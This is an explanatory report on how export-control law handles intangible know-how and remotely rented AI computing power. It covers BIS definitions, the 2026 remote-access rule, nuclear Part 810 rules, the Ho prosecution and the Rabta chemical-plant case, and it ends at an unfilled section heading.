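# Know-how and rented computing power as gaps in technology export controls

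## What can cross a border when the controlled item does not?

Export controls are laws under which a government decides which goods, software and know-how may go abroad, to whom and for what purpose. Many cover dual-use items such as machine tools, industrial chemicals and fast computer chips, which have civilian uses but can also serve an army or a weapons programme. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls these items under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which draw most of their authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA).

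Governments designed these controls mainly for physical goods, which travel with an address and a customs declaration and can be inspected by an officer. But a foreign buyer can also get what it wants without a shipment, either by acquiring knowledge, which travels in people, files and conversation, or by using a machine that stays where it is. American law has treated these two cases very differently because of a few definitions that lawmakers wrote with shipped goods in mind.

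### Licences, and why governments control inputs

BIS's *§ 772.1 Definitions of terms as used in the Export Administration Regulations* defines a licence as authority that BIS issues for "an export, reexport, or other regulated activity". The exporter applies, and officials approve or refuse. A licence requirement is therefore not a ban, but its effect depends a good deal on whether officials start out inclined to approve or refuse. Until January 2026, BIS reviewed applications to send certain semiconductors to China and Macau with a presumption of denial, which comes close to a ban. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review. Licence exceptions are standing permissions to ship items that would otherwise need a licence, on stated conditions.

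Much of what governments license in this way consists of inputs for making weapons. A state that wants a nuclear or chemical weapon can rarely buy one, so it has to build one, which requires materials, equipment and people who know how. Upstream controls restrict those inputs rather than the finished capability. The Australia Group is a set of countries that harmonise such controls against chemical and biological weapons. According to BIS, its members control precursor chemicals (the ingredients of chemical agents), biological agents, the plant and equipment for making them, and the related technology. The Nuclear Suppliers Group sets similar guidelines for exports with nuclear applications.

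The drawback of controlling inputs rather than finished weapons is that inputs also have innocent uses. A pesticide factory and a nerve-agent programme may order the same chemical, so the official has to assess the buyer as well as the chemical.

Advanced chips fit the pattern because someone who wants an AI model needs the computing power to train it but does not need to own the chips that supply that power. Training means fitting a program to very large amounts of data. BIS tightened its controls on these chips in October 2023, and its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gives as the reason China's ability to obtain technologies that would modernise its military.

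### Commodities, software and technology

BIS sorts the items it controls into commodities, software and technology. A commodity is any article, material or supply, and software means programs. "Technology", used more narrowly than in everyday speech, means information necessary for the development, production, use or upkeep of an item. A lathe is a commodity, and the instructions for building it are technology. The information can take any form, including blueprints, formulae, manuals, spoken words and whatever a visitor can learn by looking.

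The Commerce Control List, BIS's catalogue of controlled items, covers the same three kinds. It has ten categories by subject, from nuclear materials to propulsion, and each category has five groups: equipment, production and test equipment, materials, software, and technology. Each entry's code shows its category and group. Advanced AI chips come under 3A090, where the 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment. Servers that contain such chips come under 4A090, in the category for computers.

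Export control lawyers often divide technology into technical data, which are recorded information such as drawings, and technical assistance, which is help that people give, such as training or consulting. The split reflects the problem of tacit knowledge, skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. BIS's definition of "build-to-print technology" shows the limits of written information. It covers what an "inherently capable end user" needs to make a part from engineering drawings, with no help from the supplier and without learning the design method or the detailed manufacturing know-how. So the drawings are enough only for a workshop that is already good at this sort of work, and other workshops need a teacher or years of practice.

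### Export, reexport and in-country transfer

An American company that sells a chip to a distributor in Malaysia is exporting it. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* covers any shipment or transmission out of the United States, "in any manner", so emailing a design file abroad is also an export. If the distributor sends the chip on to Vietnam, that is a reexport, which BIS's *§ 734.14 Reexport* defines as a shipment or transmission from one foreign country to another. US export controls still apply to the chip, so the distributor may need an American licence. Routing goods through a third country does not avoid the controls, because BIS treats the shipment as an export to the final destination.

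If the distributor instead sells the chip to another firm in the same country, the sale is an in-country transfer. BIS's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* describes this as a change in the end use or end user of an item within the same foreign country. Under that wording, a chip can be transferred without moving if its owner starts using it for something else. BIS relied on this in 2026 when it wrote a rule for rented computing.

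Sharing knowledge can also count as an export or reexport. A deemed export is the release of controlled technology or source code (the form of a program that people write and read) to a foreign national inside the United States, which the law treats as an export to that person's country. BIS determines that country by the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. The same release in a foreign country, to a national of yet another country, is a deemed reexport.

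### Controls by list and controls by end use

An exporter has to make two checks to find out whether a sale needs a licence. BIS's licensing guidance starts with the control list. The exporter finds the item's code, notes the entry's reasons for control (such as national security or nuclear nonproliferation) and looks up the destination in a table called the Commerce Country Chart. An X where the reason and the country meet means there is a licence requirement. This is list-based control, which depends on what the item is and where it is going.

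Even where the square is blank, an end-use control may require a licence, depending on what the item will be used for. The long-standing end-use controls concern weapons. BIS's *Conforming Changes to Certain End-User/End-Use Based Controls in the EAR* (2008) deals with a group of them, for nuclear, missile, chemical and biological uses. These controls let BIS stop items that are not on the Commerce Control List. An ordinary pump needs no licence for most customers, but it does need one if the seller knows it is going to a weapons plant. One section in the group, § 744.6, bars Americans from certain activities that support weapons programmes, so it can apply to work as well as goods.

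End-use controls are flexible, but they depend heavily on what the seller knows. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that "knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller cannot avoid the control by declining to ask. BIS can also remove doubt by informing a company that a given transaction needs a licence. Without such notice, the control's effectiveness depends largely on how well the seller understands the customer.

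### An engineer who explains a centrifuge

A gas centrifuge is a fast-spinning cylinder that separates the isotopes of uranium. It can produce fuel for a reactor or, with further enrichment, material for a bomb. Suppose an engineer who has spent a career on these machines explains a design to a foreign colleague, including the shape of the rotor, the bearing, and the mistakes that wrecked the early models. When the colleague goes home, that knowledge crosses the border, but a customs officer who searched the luggage would find no controlled item.

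This is an intangible transfer, the passing of controlled software or knowledge without a physical shipment, and the law calls it a release. Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, someone releases technology by letting a foreign person inspect an item that reveals it, or by exchanging it in speech or writing, "in the United States or abroad". (The Department of Energy, not BIS, licenses most American know-how for uranium enrichment, but the same idea applies.) SLAC's *Deemed Export*, a guidance page from a physics laboratory in California, adds hands-on training with controlled equipment to the list of releases. The parties can't avoid the rule by choosing where the training takes place, because an interpretation in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions of Terms* (2019) says the export occurs when and where the customer's engineers actually receive the technology.

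The conversation may well need a licence, but this is hard to enforce because nobody checks for one before the conversation takes place. Once the colleague has understood the design, the transfer cannot be undone.

### A company that trains a model on someone else's chips

Suppose a company in Shanghai wants to train a large AI model but cannot get a licence for the chips. It signs a contract with a data centre in Malaysia whose owner bought its chips lawfully. The company's engineers log in from Shanghai, upload their data and training program, and run the job for some weeks. They then download the model's weights, the numbers that training has produced, while the chips stay in Malaysia and still belong to the data centre.

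None of the three kinds of item has gone from the data centre to Shanghai. The commodity stayed where it was, the customer used its own program, and nobody explained how to design or build a chip. The company has obtained only the use of a controlled item. Renting computing power by the hour or by contract from someone else's data centre is called infrastructure as a service (IaaS). The wider term, remote access, means using a controlled item over a network from another place. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the rules of the mid-2020s barred Chinese-headquartered companies from purchasing top AI chips but seemed to leave them free to pay for the use of such chips in other places.

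BIS had previously considered the cloud mainly as a place to store files. When BIS (2016) revised its definitions, it clarified how the controls apply to technology and software that people store or send electronically, including through cloud computing. Renting a processor is a different matter, and for years BIS advised that supplying computing capacity exports nothing to the customer. It changed this position with the interim final rule "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors" (the Remote Access Rule), in force since 19 November 2026. When announcing the rule, BIS (2026) said it wanted to stop buyers from circumventing existing restrictions through "remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries".

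The problem with rented chips was primarily legal, because no clear rule applied export controls to the rental. The data centre's operator has a contract, an invoice and a record of use, which is far more than anyone has of a conversation between two engineers. The operator can also close the account at any time, though it cannot recover a model the customer has already downloaded.

The Remote Access Rule applies only to customers that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. These customers are referred to below as restricted companies. Country Group D:5 is the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo. It has 22 members, including China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026). China here includes Hong Kong, as Morrison Foerster's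 *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes, but not Macau, which BIS names separately. A Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing firm is therefore a restricted company, but the Beijing office of a Dutch firm is not, although a chip sent to that office is still an export to China.

### Measuring computing power

A customs form can count chips. Rented computing needs some other unit, because the customer buys capacity and may not care which chips supply it. BIS uses total processing performance (TPP):

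TPP = peak operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second at its peak, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832.

Multiplying by the bit length keeps a chip from scoring higher just because it works with shorter, less precise numbers. A chip that performed half as many operations at 16 bits would get the same score, 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. Adjusted Peak Performance, an older measure in the EAR, counts only operations of 64 bits or more, so it would leave out the short-number arithmetic that AI chips excel at.

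The Remote Access Rule sets a threshold of 12 million aggregate TPP, which is the combined TPP of all the covered chips in a group. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a data centre's service to restricted companies requires a licence above this threshold. One H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the threshold is equivalent to just under 758 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a similar figure of about 750, citing the news site TechCrunch.

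TPP is a rate, like horsepower, so it does not account for how long the chips are used. A customer who rents 700 H100s for a year can do about twelve times as much computing as one who rents them for a month, but the aggregate TPP is 11.1 million in both cases.

### Five ways to obtain a capability

A trained model can also cross a border as a file. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, BIS brought the weights of certain closed models (those whose developers do not publish the weights) under the EAR in January 2025. It did so through the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that also covered advanced chips, which BIS never enforced and formally rescinded in November 2026. The remaining control is indirect, because it applies to the use of computing power rather than to the file. According to Jones Day, the Remote Access Rule also requires a licence to train or supply models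 through remote access for companies tied to D:5 countries.

| Transaction | What the buyer obtains | What crosses the border | Legal concept that might catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipped chip | The chip itself, for as long as it lasts | A commodity | Export or reexport, with a licence requirement by list |
| Drawing | Technical data, enough for a capable workshop | A file or a sheet of paper; nothing at first, if a foreign national reads it inside the United States | Export of technology, or deemed export |
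| Training visit | Technical assistance, including some tacit knowledge | A person, on the way home | Release of technology: deemed export if the visit is in the United States, export or deemed reexport if it is abroad |
| Rented chip | Computing power for a time, and whatever it produces | The customer's data and program going in, results coming out | No settled concept before November 2026; since then an end-use control on the chips, above 12 million aggregate TPP |
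| Downloaded model | A finished product of computing power | A file of weights | The AI Diffusion Rule's control on closed weights, now rescinded; otherwise only the end-use control on the chips behind the model |

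## How did nuclear rules try to control know-how?

In American law, section 57b of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 governs the centrifuge conversation described above, whether or not anyone ships anything. The text on govinfo forbids anyone without authorisation to "directly or indirectly engage or participate" in making or developing special nuclear material abroad. Special nuclear material means plutonium, uranium-233, or uranium with more than 0.711 per cent uranium-235 by weight, which is about the natural share. Uranium therefore counts as soon as someone enriches it, even if only for power-station fuel.

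Under the EAR, an official determines whether an item has moved. Section 57b instead applies to people who take part in an activity abroad, so it covers an engineer who helps a foreign plant by supplying a pump, a drawing or a few hours of advice.

The word "indirectly" extends the section well into ordinary electricity generation. A power reactor makes electricity, but plutonium also forms in its fuel. The Department of Energy's *Part 810 Frequently Asked Questions* gives this as the reason for controlling commercial reactor technology, so many of the people who have to follow the rules work for utilities and reactor vendors and have nothing to do with weapons.

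### What counts as assistance

The Department of Energy applies section 57b through 10 CFR Part 810, "Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy Activities". The regulation defines technology as technical data and assistance, the same two categories that export lawyers use elsewhere. Technical data include blueprints, formulae, manuals, algorithms and computer codes. Assistance covers "instruction, skills, training, working knowledge, consulting services". "Working knowledge" is about as close as a regulation can get to naming tacit knowledge. The Secretary of Energy can also add other forms of assistance to the list, which makes it hard to avoid the rule by using one that the drafters left out.

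The help must relate to one of nine listed activities, which include enriching uranium, making reactor fuel, building or running reactors, and reprocessing (chemically separating plutonium from used fuel). For reactors, the regulation covers the parts inside or attached to the reactor vessel, the equipment that controls the power level, and the equipment that handles the primary coolant. It does not cover diesel generators or switchyards. According to the Department of Energy, it also does not cover the turbine generator of a boiling water reactor, even though the steam comes from the primary coolant loop.

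The controls also cover small amounts of help. The Department of Energy's *Guidance to the Revised Part 810 Regulation* (2016) sets no minimum share of American technology below which they stop applying. It also treats any one of operation, installation, maintenance or repair as "use" of a reactor, so advice on repairing a single component is enough to trigger the controls.

Part 810 excludes publicly available information and the results of fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. Both exclusions are narrower than they sound. A company may give a foreign customer a seminar drawn from the public databases of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors. But the Department of Energy warns that the controls may cover an unpublished interpretation or analysis of public information, and customers are often paying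 for that kind of analysis, such as an expert's judgement about which published method works and why.

A university research project for a company is exempt if the university may publish the results. A project involving the same physics is not exempt if the company can review the results before publication and remove what it wants to keep as a trade secret.

### Permission in advance, and permission by application

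An activity that falls under Part 810 needs one of two kinds of permission. One is a general authorisation, a standing permission that requires no application. The main general authorisation covers activities in countries listed in Appendix A of the regulation. For example, an American company may give a French firm the design of a commercial reactor without asking first, but it must report to the Department of Energy within 30 days of starting. The company must also have an agreement with the French firm requiring the department's written approval before the firm retransfers the technology anywhere the general authorisation would not cover.

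By the time the report arrives, the know-how may already have been transferred. The department accepts this because it already judged the destination when it put the country on the list.

The Secretary decides each application for a specific authorisation individually. Applicants need this authorisation for any country not on the list. They also need it for the most sensitive work in any country, such as enrichment, reprocessing and the production of heavy water (used in some reactors that run on natural uranium). A French firm could therefore receive a reactor design freely, but sending it a centrifuge design required specific authorisation.

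According to the Department of Energy, the applicant writes a letter stating who will receive what, why, and at what approximate value. An official checks that the letter is complete and gets an independent technical review from one of the department's laboratories. The file then goes to the Departments of Commerce and Defense and the NRC for consultation, and to the State Department, which must agree. These agencies should reply within 30 days. Before the Secretary of Energy gives the final signature, the State Department also obtains a written promise of peaceful use from the foreign government through the American embassy, and the US government does not control how long that takes.

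The test is whether the activity would be "inimical to the interest of the United States". The factors include the country's safeguards (inspections and accounting to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use), the importance of the technology relative to what the country already has, and whether it could get comparable help elsewhere. The last two factors suit know-how well, because a lecture that might save one country's engineers years of work carries little risk where engineers already do what it teaches.

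The rules provide faster routes for safety assistance. In a radiological emergency, help may go ahead if the department has been notified and does not object within 48 hours. Operational safety advice to an existing, safeguarded civilian reactor needs written approval, which the department aims to give within 45 days.

### The reversal of 2015

Until 2015, the Department of Energy kept a list of countries for which technology transfers needed specific authorisation, and most reactor technology could go to all other countries under a general authorisation. The department's *Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy Activities* (2015), the first comprehensive update since 1986, instead lists the destinations that are generally authorised, and transfers to any other country require an application. The department chose the authorised destinations mainly from countries that have a "123 agreement", a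 treaty-like agreement for civil nuclear cooperation with the United States.

The change matters most for countries that nobody had thought much about. Such a country used to stay off the list until an official noticed a risk and added it, but now it stays on the slow route until an official is satisfied that it can come off. Some destinations lost their standing permission immediately, and companies had 180 days to report or apply for work already under way.

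The list changes over time. Mexico had been generally authorised for power-reactor technology, but the 2015 rule limited this to a few named projects. By September 2025, eCFR's *Appendix A to Part 810* listed Mexico without any limit, while Chile still had one. China and India were not on the list.

The Department of Energy continued to widen the list of generally authorised destinations in 2025 and 2026. Its *Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy Activities* (2025) added the Philippines and Singapore in November 2025. The Secretary signed a determination adding Thailand in April 2026, and it appeared in the Federal Register on 14 May, according to Morgan Lewis' *DOE Adds Thailand to Part 810 ‘Generally Authorized’ Destination List* (2026). That brought the total to 51 destinations, according to the Department of Energy (2026). The wording of the general authorisations, as given in eCFR's *Generally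 authorized activities*, was the same in June 2026 as in May 2025. The department has therefore changed which countries qualify without changing what it counts as assistance.

A place on the list saves companies the work of an application. Small businesses told the department that a first application took up to 40 hours of legal help.

### The foreign colleague in the next office

Part 810 has its own rule on deemed exports, which applies wherever the foreign national receives the technology. BIS looks only at a person's latest citizenship or permanent residency, but the Department of Energy considers all of them. A citizen of Iran who becomes a permanent resident of France still counts as an Iranian citizen, and the department advises employers to ask. The rule does not treat American permanent residents or people with asylum or refugee status as foreign nationals.

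The rule applies when an employer gives a worker controlled information, not when it hires the worker. For a worker from an unlisted country, the employer can use a general authorisation if the worker signs a confidentiality agreement and has unescorted access to an NRC-licensed plant, which the NRC's rules allow only after screening. The employer must also report the access.

Other cases need a specific authorisation. The applicant lists the worker's education, job history and every country where the worker has lived for more than six months. The worker signs a statement promising not to disclose the technology without the department's consent and never to use it for a nuclear explosive or any military purpose, "during or after" the employment. This promise is the regulation's only control over the knowledge a former employee retains, and it would be difficult to enforce against someone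 who has returned home.

### A video call to a reactor builder

An American engineer in Ohio might spend two hours on a video call advising a South Korean company on the coolant pumps of a reactor it is building in South Korea. She shows no documents and records nothing.

Suppose a consultant under American jurisdiction gives advice about primary coolant pumps on a call, drawing on her experience and not on published reports. Part 810 applies to her wherever she is. It covers these pumps and treats consulting as assistance, so an unrecorded conversation counts as much as a file. The call therefore needs an authorisation.

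She can make the call under the general authorisation for listed countries, because South Korea is on the Appendix A list. She needs the agreement on retransfer first, and must report within 30 days of starting. She cannot use the 45-day safety route, because it covers only reactors that already exist. The Department of Energy addresses this point in a nearly identical case, where a firm wants to advise a foreign company on best operating practices while the company builds new reactors.

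Small changes to the call lead to different answers:

| Change | Result under Part 810 |
|---|---|
| She discusses only the diesel generators | No authorisation needed |
| She repeats only what the NRC has published | No authorisation needed, though her own unpublished analysis may need one |
| The South Korean company will build the reactor in India | Specific authorisation, because the department looks to the final end user |
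| A Chinese citizen on the company's staff joins the call | Specific authorisation for the transfer to that person |
| The talk turns to enriching the fuel | Specific authorisation, even for South Korea |

The last two changes could happen in the middle of a conversation, where only the people talking would notice. Compliance therefore depends heavily on whether the engineer knows the rule. The department encourages companies to train their staff, may take that training into account when it reviews an application, and wants companies to report their own violations within 30 days of discovering them. Penalties also encourage compliance. A wilful violation can bring ten years in prison, or life if the offender meant to injure the United States or aid a foreign nation. In 2025, the maximum civil penalty was $127,973 per violation.

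### Plants that copy other plants

Know-how is hard to control after the first transfer, even when that transfer is lawful. Suppose a country lawfully buys an enrichment plant along with the training to run it, and ten years later its engineers build a second plant. The seller has shipped nothing new, and the country's government can claim that its own people worked out the design. Anyone trying to disprove this would have to trace the design back to what foreign workers remembered or kept in their files.

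The Nuclear Suppliers Group dealt with this problem in its first published guidelines, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the body that inspects civilian nuclear plants, issued in 1978 as INFCIRC/254. The current guidelines define technology much as Part 810 does, as technical data or technical assistance, and exclude public information and basic scientific research. They are not a treaty, and each member government carries them out through its own law, which in the United States includes Part 810.

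Under the 1978 rule, a government that wanted to buy an enrichment, reprocessing or heavy-water plant, or the technology for one, first had to accept IAEA safeguards on any later plant "of the same type" that it built on its territory within an agreed period. Two plants were of the same type if they used the same or similar physical or chemical processes. Any such plant built in that period counted as a product of the transferred technology, and inspectors had a right to enter it.

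Suppose a country bought a centrifuge plant and agreed to a period of 20 years (an illustrative number). If it built another centrifuge plant in the twelfth year, the IAEA would need to establish only the process and the date, not that anyone had copied a drawing. A plant that enriched uranium with lasers would presumably fall outside the promise, because the physical process is different.

The presumption of copying is a clever rule because it doesn't require anyone to track the knowledge itself. Knowledge can spread without leaving a trace, but making a significant amount of nuclear material still requires a plant, which has a location and a process that inspectors can identify. The presumption also means the supplier no longer has to prove copying, because the recipient has already agreed to inspection, even if its engineers invented the second plant on their own. That is somewhat unfair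 to an honest inventor, but the burden is fairly small because the plant is inspected, not banned.

This arrangement had gaps. It applied only for an agreed period, but the recipient kept the know-how afterwards. It covered only plants in the recipient state, so it did not reach know-how passed on to a third country. Nor could it be applied to a secret plant until somebody found it. Because the promise was part of a lawful sale, it was useless against someone who took designs without permission, as the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan did with European centrifuge technology in the 1970s. Finally, it mattered mainly for countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), because the treaty's members without nuclear weapons already have to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material.

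Current American rules also try to prevent recipients of enrichment plants from copying them. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the Secretary may approve an enrichment project only if the recipient takes the plant under conditions that "do not permit or enable unauthorized replication". The applicant must show that, as far as practicable, it will withhold the know-how for designing and manufacturing the equipment. The recipient still gets what it needs for regulation and for safe installation and operation. In principle, it can then run the equipment without learning how to make more, but this separation is unlikely to be perfect because operators learn about the equipment over years of using it.

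### United States v. Szuhsiung Ho

The best-documented attempt to apply section 57b to know-how is the case of Szuhsiung (Allen) Ho, a nuclear engineer and naturalised American citizen. He ran a small company, Energy Technology International, from his home in Delaware, and advised China General Nuclear Power Company, a state-owned reactor builder. The Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2016) charged him, his company and the Chinese firm with a conspiracy that began in about 1997. The description below of the engineers' work comes from the indictment, so it is the prosecution's account.

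Ho recruited American experts and paid them to help with four projects: a small modular reactor, nuclear fuel assemblies, a detector system inside the reactor core, and checks on computer codes that model reactors. Some of what they passed on was technical data. In November 2013, a manager at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, brought three reports from an industry research institute to China. He had access to them because his employer was a member of the institute.

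Most of what the engineers provided was assistance. In September 2010 two fuel engineers travelled to China with slide presentations they had prepared on the design of fuel rods and assemblies, and stayed for almost three weeks. Others sent written answers to lists of questions about testing how well fuel components resist shaking. One helped a Chinese employee find errors in fuel-performance codes by email, and the employee thanked him as "a real good teacher". Another, who drew much of his contribution from memory, wrote that he was adding to his material "as I continue to review in my mind my past work" at an American company.

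The indictment lists modest payments, including $15,555.20 for services in 2013 and 2014 and $22,698.54 for consulting and travel. In a 2009 email, Ho explained that the Chinese company wanted to "bypass the research stage" and be able to design and manufacture the instruments independently after the project ended. This is the copying problem again, but without a supplier's promise, because nobody had applied for an authorisation.

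Neither the indictment nor the Department of Justice's announcement of the sentence, *U.S. Nuclear Engineer Sentenced to 24 Months in Prison*, explains how investigators first learned of the scheme. The investigation involved the FBI, the Tennessee Valley Authority's inspector general, the part of the Energy Department that runs Part 810, and Homeland Security Investigations. The evidence prosecutors set out consists largely of emails, trips and payments surrounding the transfer. If the same engineers had talked to a visitor over dinner, without an invoice, investigators would have had much less evidence to find.

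Ho pleaded guilty in January 2017 to conspiring to take part in producing special nuclear material abroad without authorisation. Later that year a court fined him $20,000 and sentenced him to 24 months in prison and one year of supervised release. He had faced up to ten years in prison and a $250,000 fine, according to King's College London's *US engineer sentenced in nuclear espionage case*. Under the plea agreement, the government dropped the remaining counts, including a charge of conspiring to act as an agent of China.

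The case shows that section 57b can cover lectures, answers to questions and help with software, which a law about goods would miss. It is weaker evidence that the rule stops such transfers, because by the prosecution's dates the conspiracy ran for about 19 years before the indictment. In December 2009, one recruit wrote to Ho that they should check for legal issues in a transfer of nuclear technology to China, but the work went ahead and the group never obtained an authorisation.

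Ho maintained that he was not trying to help China make nuclear weapons, according to IBTimes UK's *Taiwanese-American engineer jailed for 2 years after leaking nuclear secrets to China*. The prosecution did not need to prove otherwise, because section 57b also covers unauthorised help with civilian reactors. China had had nuclear weapons since 1964, and the indictment describes a commercial benefit to the Chinese company, which could develop reactor components faster and at lower cost.

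## How did chemical weapons rules deal with know-how?

Szuhsiung Ho went to prison for arranging unauthorised help with civilian reactors, but in West Germany in the 1980s an engineer could advise on building a poison gas plant abroad without committing a crime. The government controlled exports of chemical equipment but not the knowledge of how to build a plant with it, and the firm Imhausen-Chemie sold that knowledge to Libya.

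Chemical know-how is harder to control than centrifuge know-how because so much of it is public. Universities teach the engineering that a pesticide or medicine factory needs, and a chemical weapons plant needs much of the same training. Zanders (1990), in *Chemical Weapons Proliferation*, noted that many developing countries were building chemical industries and judged that the potential to make crude chemical weapons was widespread. A rule for chemistry as broad as Part 810 would cover a large share of the world's chemical engineers, so chemical weapons rules depend much more on what the help is for.

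### Plans for a factory in Hong Kong

In November 1984, Imhausen signed a contract with a Hong Kong company, Pen Tsao-Materia-Medica-Center, to supply know-how for a plant that would make fine chemicals and pharmaceutical ingredients. The price was 32.4 million Deutschmarks. West Germany's federal government reported these details to parliament after auditors examined the firm's books (Bundesregierung, 1989). Imhausen had delivered production documents, technical data and process descriptions.

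The Hong Kong project was a cover for the real plant, code-named "Pharma 150", at Rabta, about 45 miles south of Tripoli. Time's *The Wages of Death* describes Pen Tsao as a dummy company set up by Jürgen Hippenstiel-Imhausen, the head of the firm. West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, concluded from seized papers that Imhausen and its branches had played a leading part in planning all 30 of the Rabta plant's buildings.

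Imhausen asked Salzgitter Industriebau, a subsidiary of a state-owned steel group, to draw up blueprints, according to a report in the magazine Stern cited in the Los Angeles Times' *German Firm Reportedly Knew Libya Toxic Gas Plan* (1989). Stern also claimed that Salzgitter knew the plant would make toxic substances. According to a speech recorded in the US Senate's *Warnings of West German Involvement in Libya's Poison Gas Complex* (1989), 45 Salzgitter engineers worked on the design.

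Libya also needed skilled people from abroad. A partner intelligence service told the BND that Imhausen employees had helped start up the plant in August 1988 and had possibly repaired some damage. When German and American experts compared their assessments in January 1989, they agreed that Libya could not repair or finish the plant alone.

### Why the investigators found nothing illegal

West German officials had an early warning. In July 1985, the embassy in Moscow passed on a tip that Imhausen had signed a contract in Hong Kong for a pharmaceutical project whose real destination might be Libya. Specialists on the project had become suspicious because the customer wanted glass pipes instead of steel ones and kept the site secret. (The US Senate speech dates the warning to July 1984, but the German date fits better with a contract signed that November.)

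The BND replied that glass pipes were no sign of weapons production. The licensing office found no export licence applications from Imhausen in its files, but Imhausen did not need a licence for what it was selling. Since August 1984, exporters had needed a licence for chemical plants and parts suitable for making highly toxic compounds, but not for the know-how to build those plants. The separate law on weapons of war covered finished weapons but, as Zanders notes, not their components or the related know-how.

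The law was just as weak on advice. The German government told parliament that Germans who helped to build a chemical weapons plant abroad, whether through physical work or technical advice, committed no offence under existing law. In November 1988, foreign ministry officials preparing their minister for talks in Washington had already written that even if Germans were working at the Libyan plant, the government could not act against them for the work alone.

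Customs investigators then spent several weeks collecting the papers of IBI, a Frankfurt company that handled purchasing for the project. In one batch of twelve boxes, about a quarter of the material was construction drawings, overviews and blueprints. The investigators searched all this for evidence of illegal shipments of goods and found none. They had good evidence of a transfer of know-how, but this was not a crime.

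### Convictions for goods

Prosecutors opened a formal investigation on 13 January 1989, after American officials had pressed the matter and newspapers had reported on it. By March 1990 they had 19 suspects, according to *Zum Problem einer Proliferation von chemischen Massenvernichtungsmitteln* (1990), the German government's answer to parliamentary questions from the Green Party.

One item under investigation was Teleperm M, a general-purpose electronic process control system. Its manufacturer could export it almost anywhere without a licence, and officials had given the company a certificate confirming this. The system needed a licence only if someone had specially programmed it to run chemical equipment that was itself subject to export controls. Whether the manufacturer could legally ship it without a licence therefore depended on know-how that a customs officer could not see from the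 outside.

In June 1990, a Mannheim court sentenced Hippenstiel-Imhausen to five years in prison for breaking export laws and evading tax, as the Los Angeles Times' *W. German Guilty in Libyan Plant Case* (1990) reported. Time blamed "glaring weaknesses" in West German law for the narrow choice of charges. According to JTA's *West German Gets Five-Year Sentence for Helping Libya with Chemical Plant*, he admitted illegally selling equipment, substances and know-how, although the government said the know-how had needed no licence.

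Reports differ on whether he confessed to knowing the plant's purpose. JTA wrote that he would not say, while Time wrote that he admitted realising soon after taking the contract that the plant was for nerve gas. Shipping controlled equipment without a licence was illegal whether or not he knew, which made the question less important.

In October 1991, Imhausen's senior chemist and two leading engineers received sentences of 10 to 16 months and fines totalling more than $150,000. The Los Angeles Times' *3 Germans Sentenced in Libya Poison Gas Case* gives their offence as illegally exporting components of the factory, though their main contribution was presumably their expertise.

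### The German reforms

The West German government started closing the gap in 1989. By March 1990 it had introduced controls on technology transfers, and parliament was considering criminal provisions that officials called the "lex Rabta". The plan included punishing people who worked on forbidden weapons projects abroad. Zanders reports that the bill missed its deadline of 1 January 1990 and that critics blamed delaying tactics by the governing Christian Democrats, who also wanted shorter prison sentences.

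Parliament passed the law later that year. The law makes it a crime to develop or produce chemical weapons, or to promote their development or production by others, and it applies to Germans wherever they act. Germany's foreign trade rules also came to require a licence for certain technical help that Germans give abroad. After these changes, both the engineer at Rabta and the firm that shipped the parts risked prosecution.

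A later case shows why controls on exported goods were not enough. A man named Berger was convicted for his part in delivering and installing equipment for a Libyan chemical weapons plant, according to an AFP report in the Mail & Guardian. Indian engineers built the plant in 1994 while Berger observed the construction. An Indian company supplied the equipment, so European customs officers would have had no shipment to stop.

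### A ban on helping, in any way

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997, bans chemical weapons worldwide. Its detailed verification system covers chemicals and the places that make them. Three schedules list toxic chemicals and their ingredients, governments declare the relevant facilities, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons visit them. No schedule lists know-how, and governments do not have to declare who has trained whom.

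The Chemical Weapons Convention covers know-how only through a general ban. In Article I(1)(d) (*CWC Treaty, Article I*, US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site), each member undertakes never "to assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" to do what the treaty prohibits. "In any way" covers blueprints, training courses and even brief advice. But the ban applies only to help with a prohibited activity, so a professor can teach anyone the chemistry of toxic compounds as long as the professor is not helping with a weapon.

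This wording avoids the problem of deciding which chemical knowledge is dangerous. Unlike Part 810, it also does not require anyone to ask permission in advance, so a government may learn about the help only after the recipient has it.

The treaty binds governments, so each must write the ban into law for its own people. Article VII requires criminal legislation that also covers a country's nationals when they act abroad, which West German law had failed to do. *The Compliance Provisions*, a study of the treaty's enforcement system, calls this duty to legislate possibly its most important innovation.

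National law still determines much, including the penalties, investigative resources and what a prosecutor has to prove about the helper's state of mind. Kiribati's act, which PacLII publishes, copies the assistance ban almost word for word and applies it to any person who acts "intentionally or recklessly". Because the act covers recklessness, in a case like Rabta an engineer who suspects that the medicine factory is a cover and carries on anyway may be guilty even if prosecutors can't show that he knew.

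### What the Australia Group added

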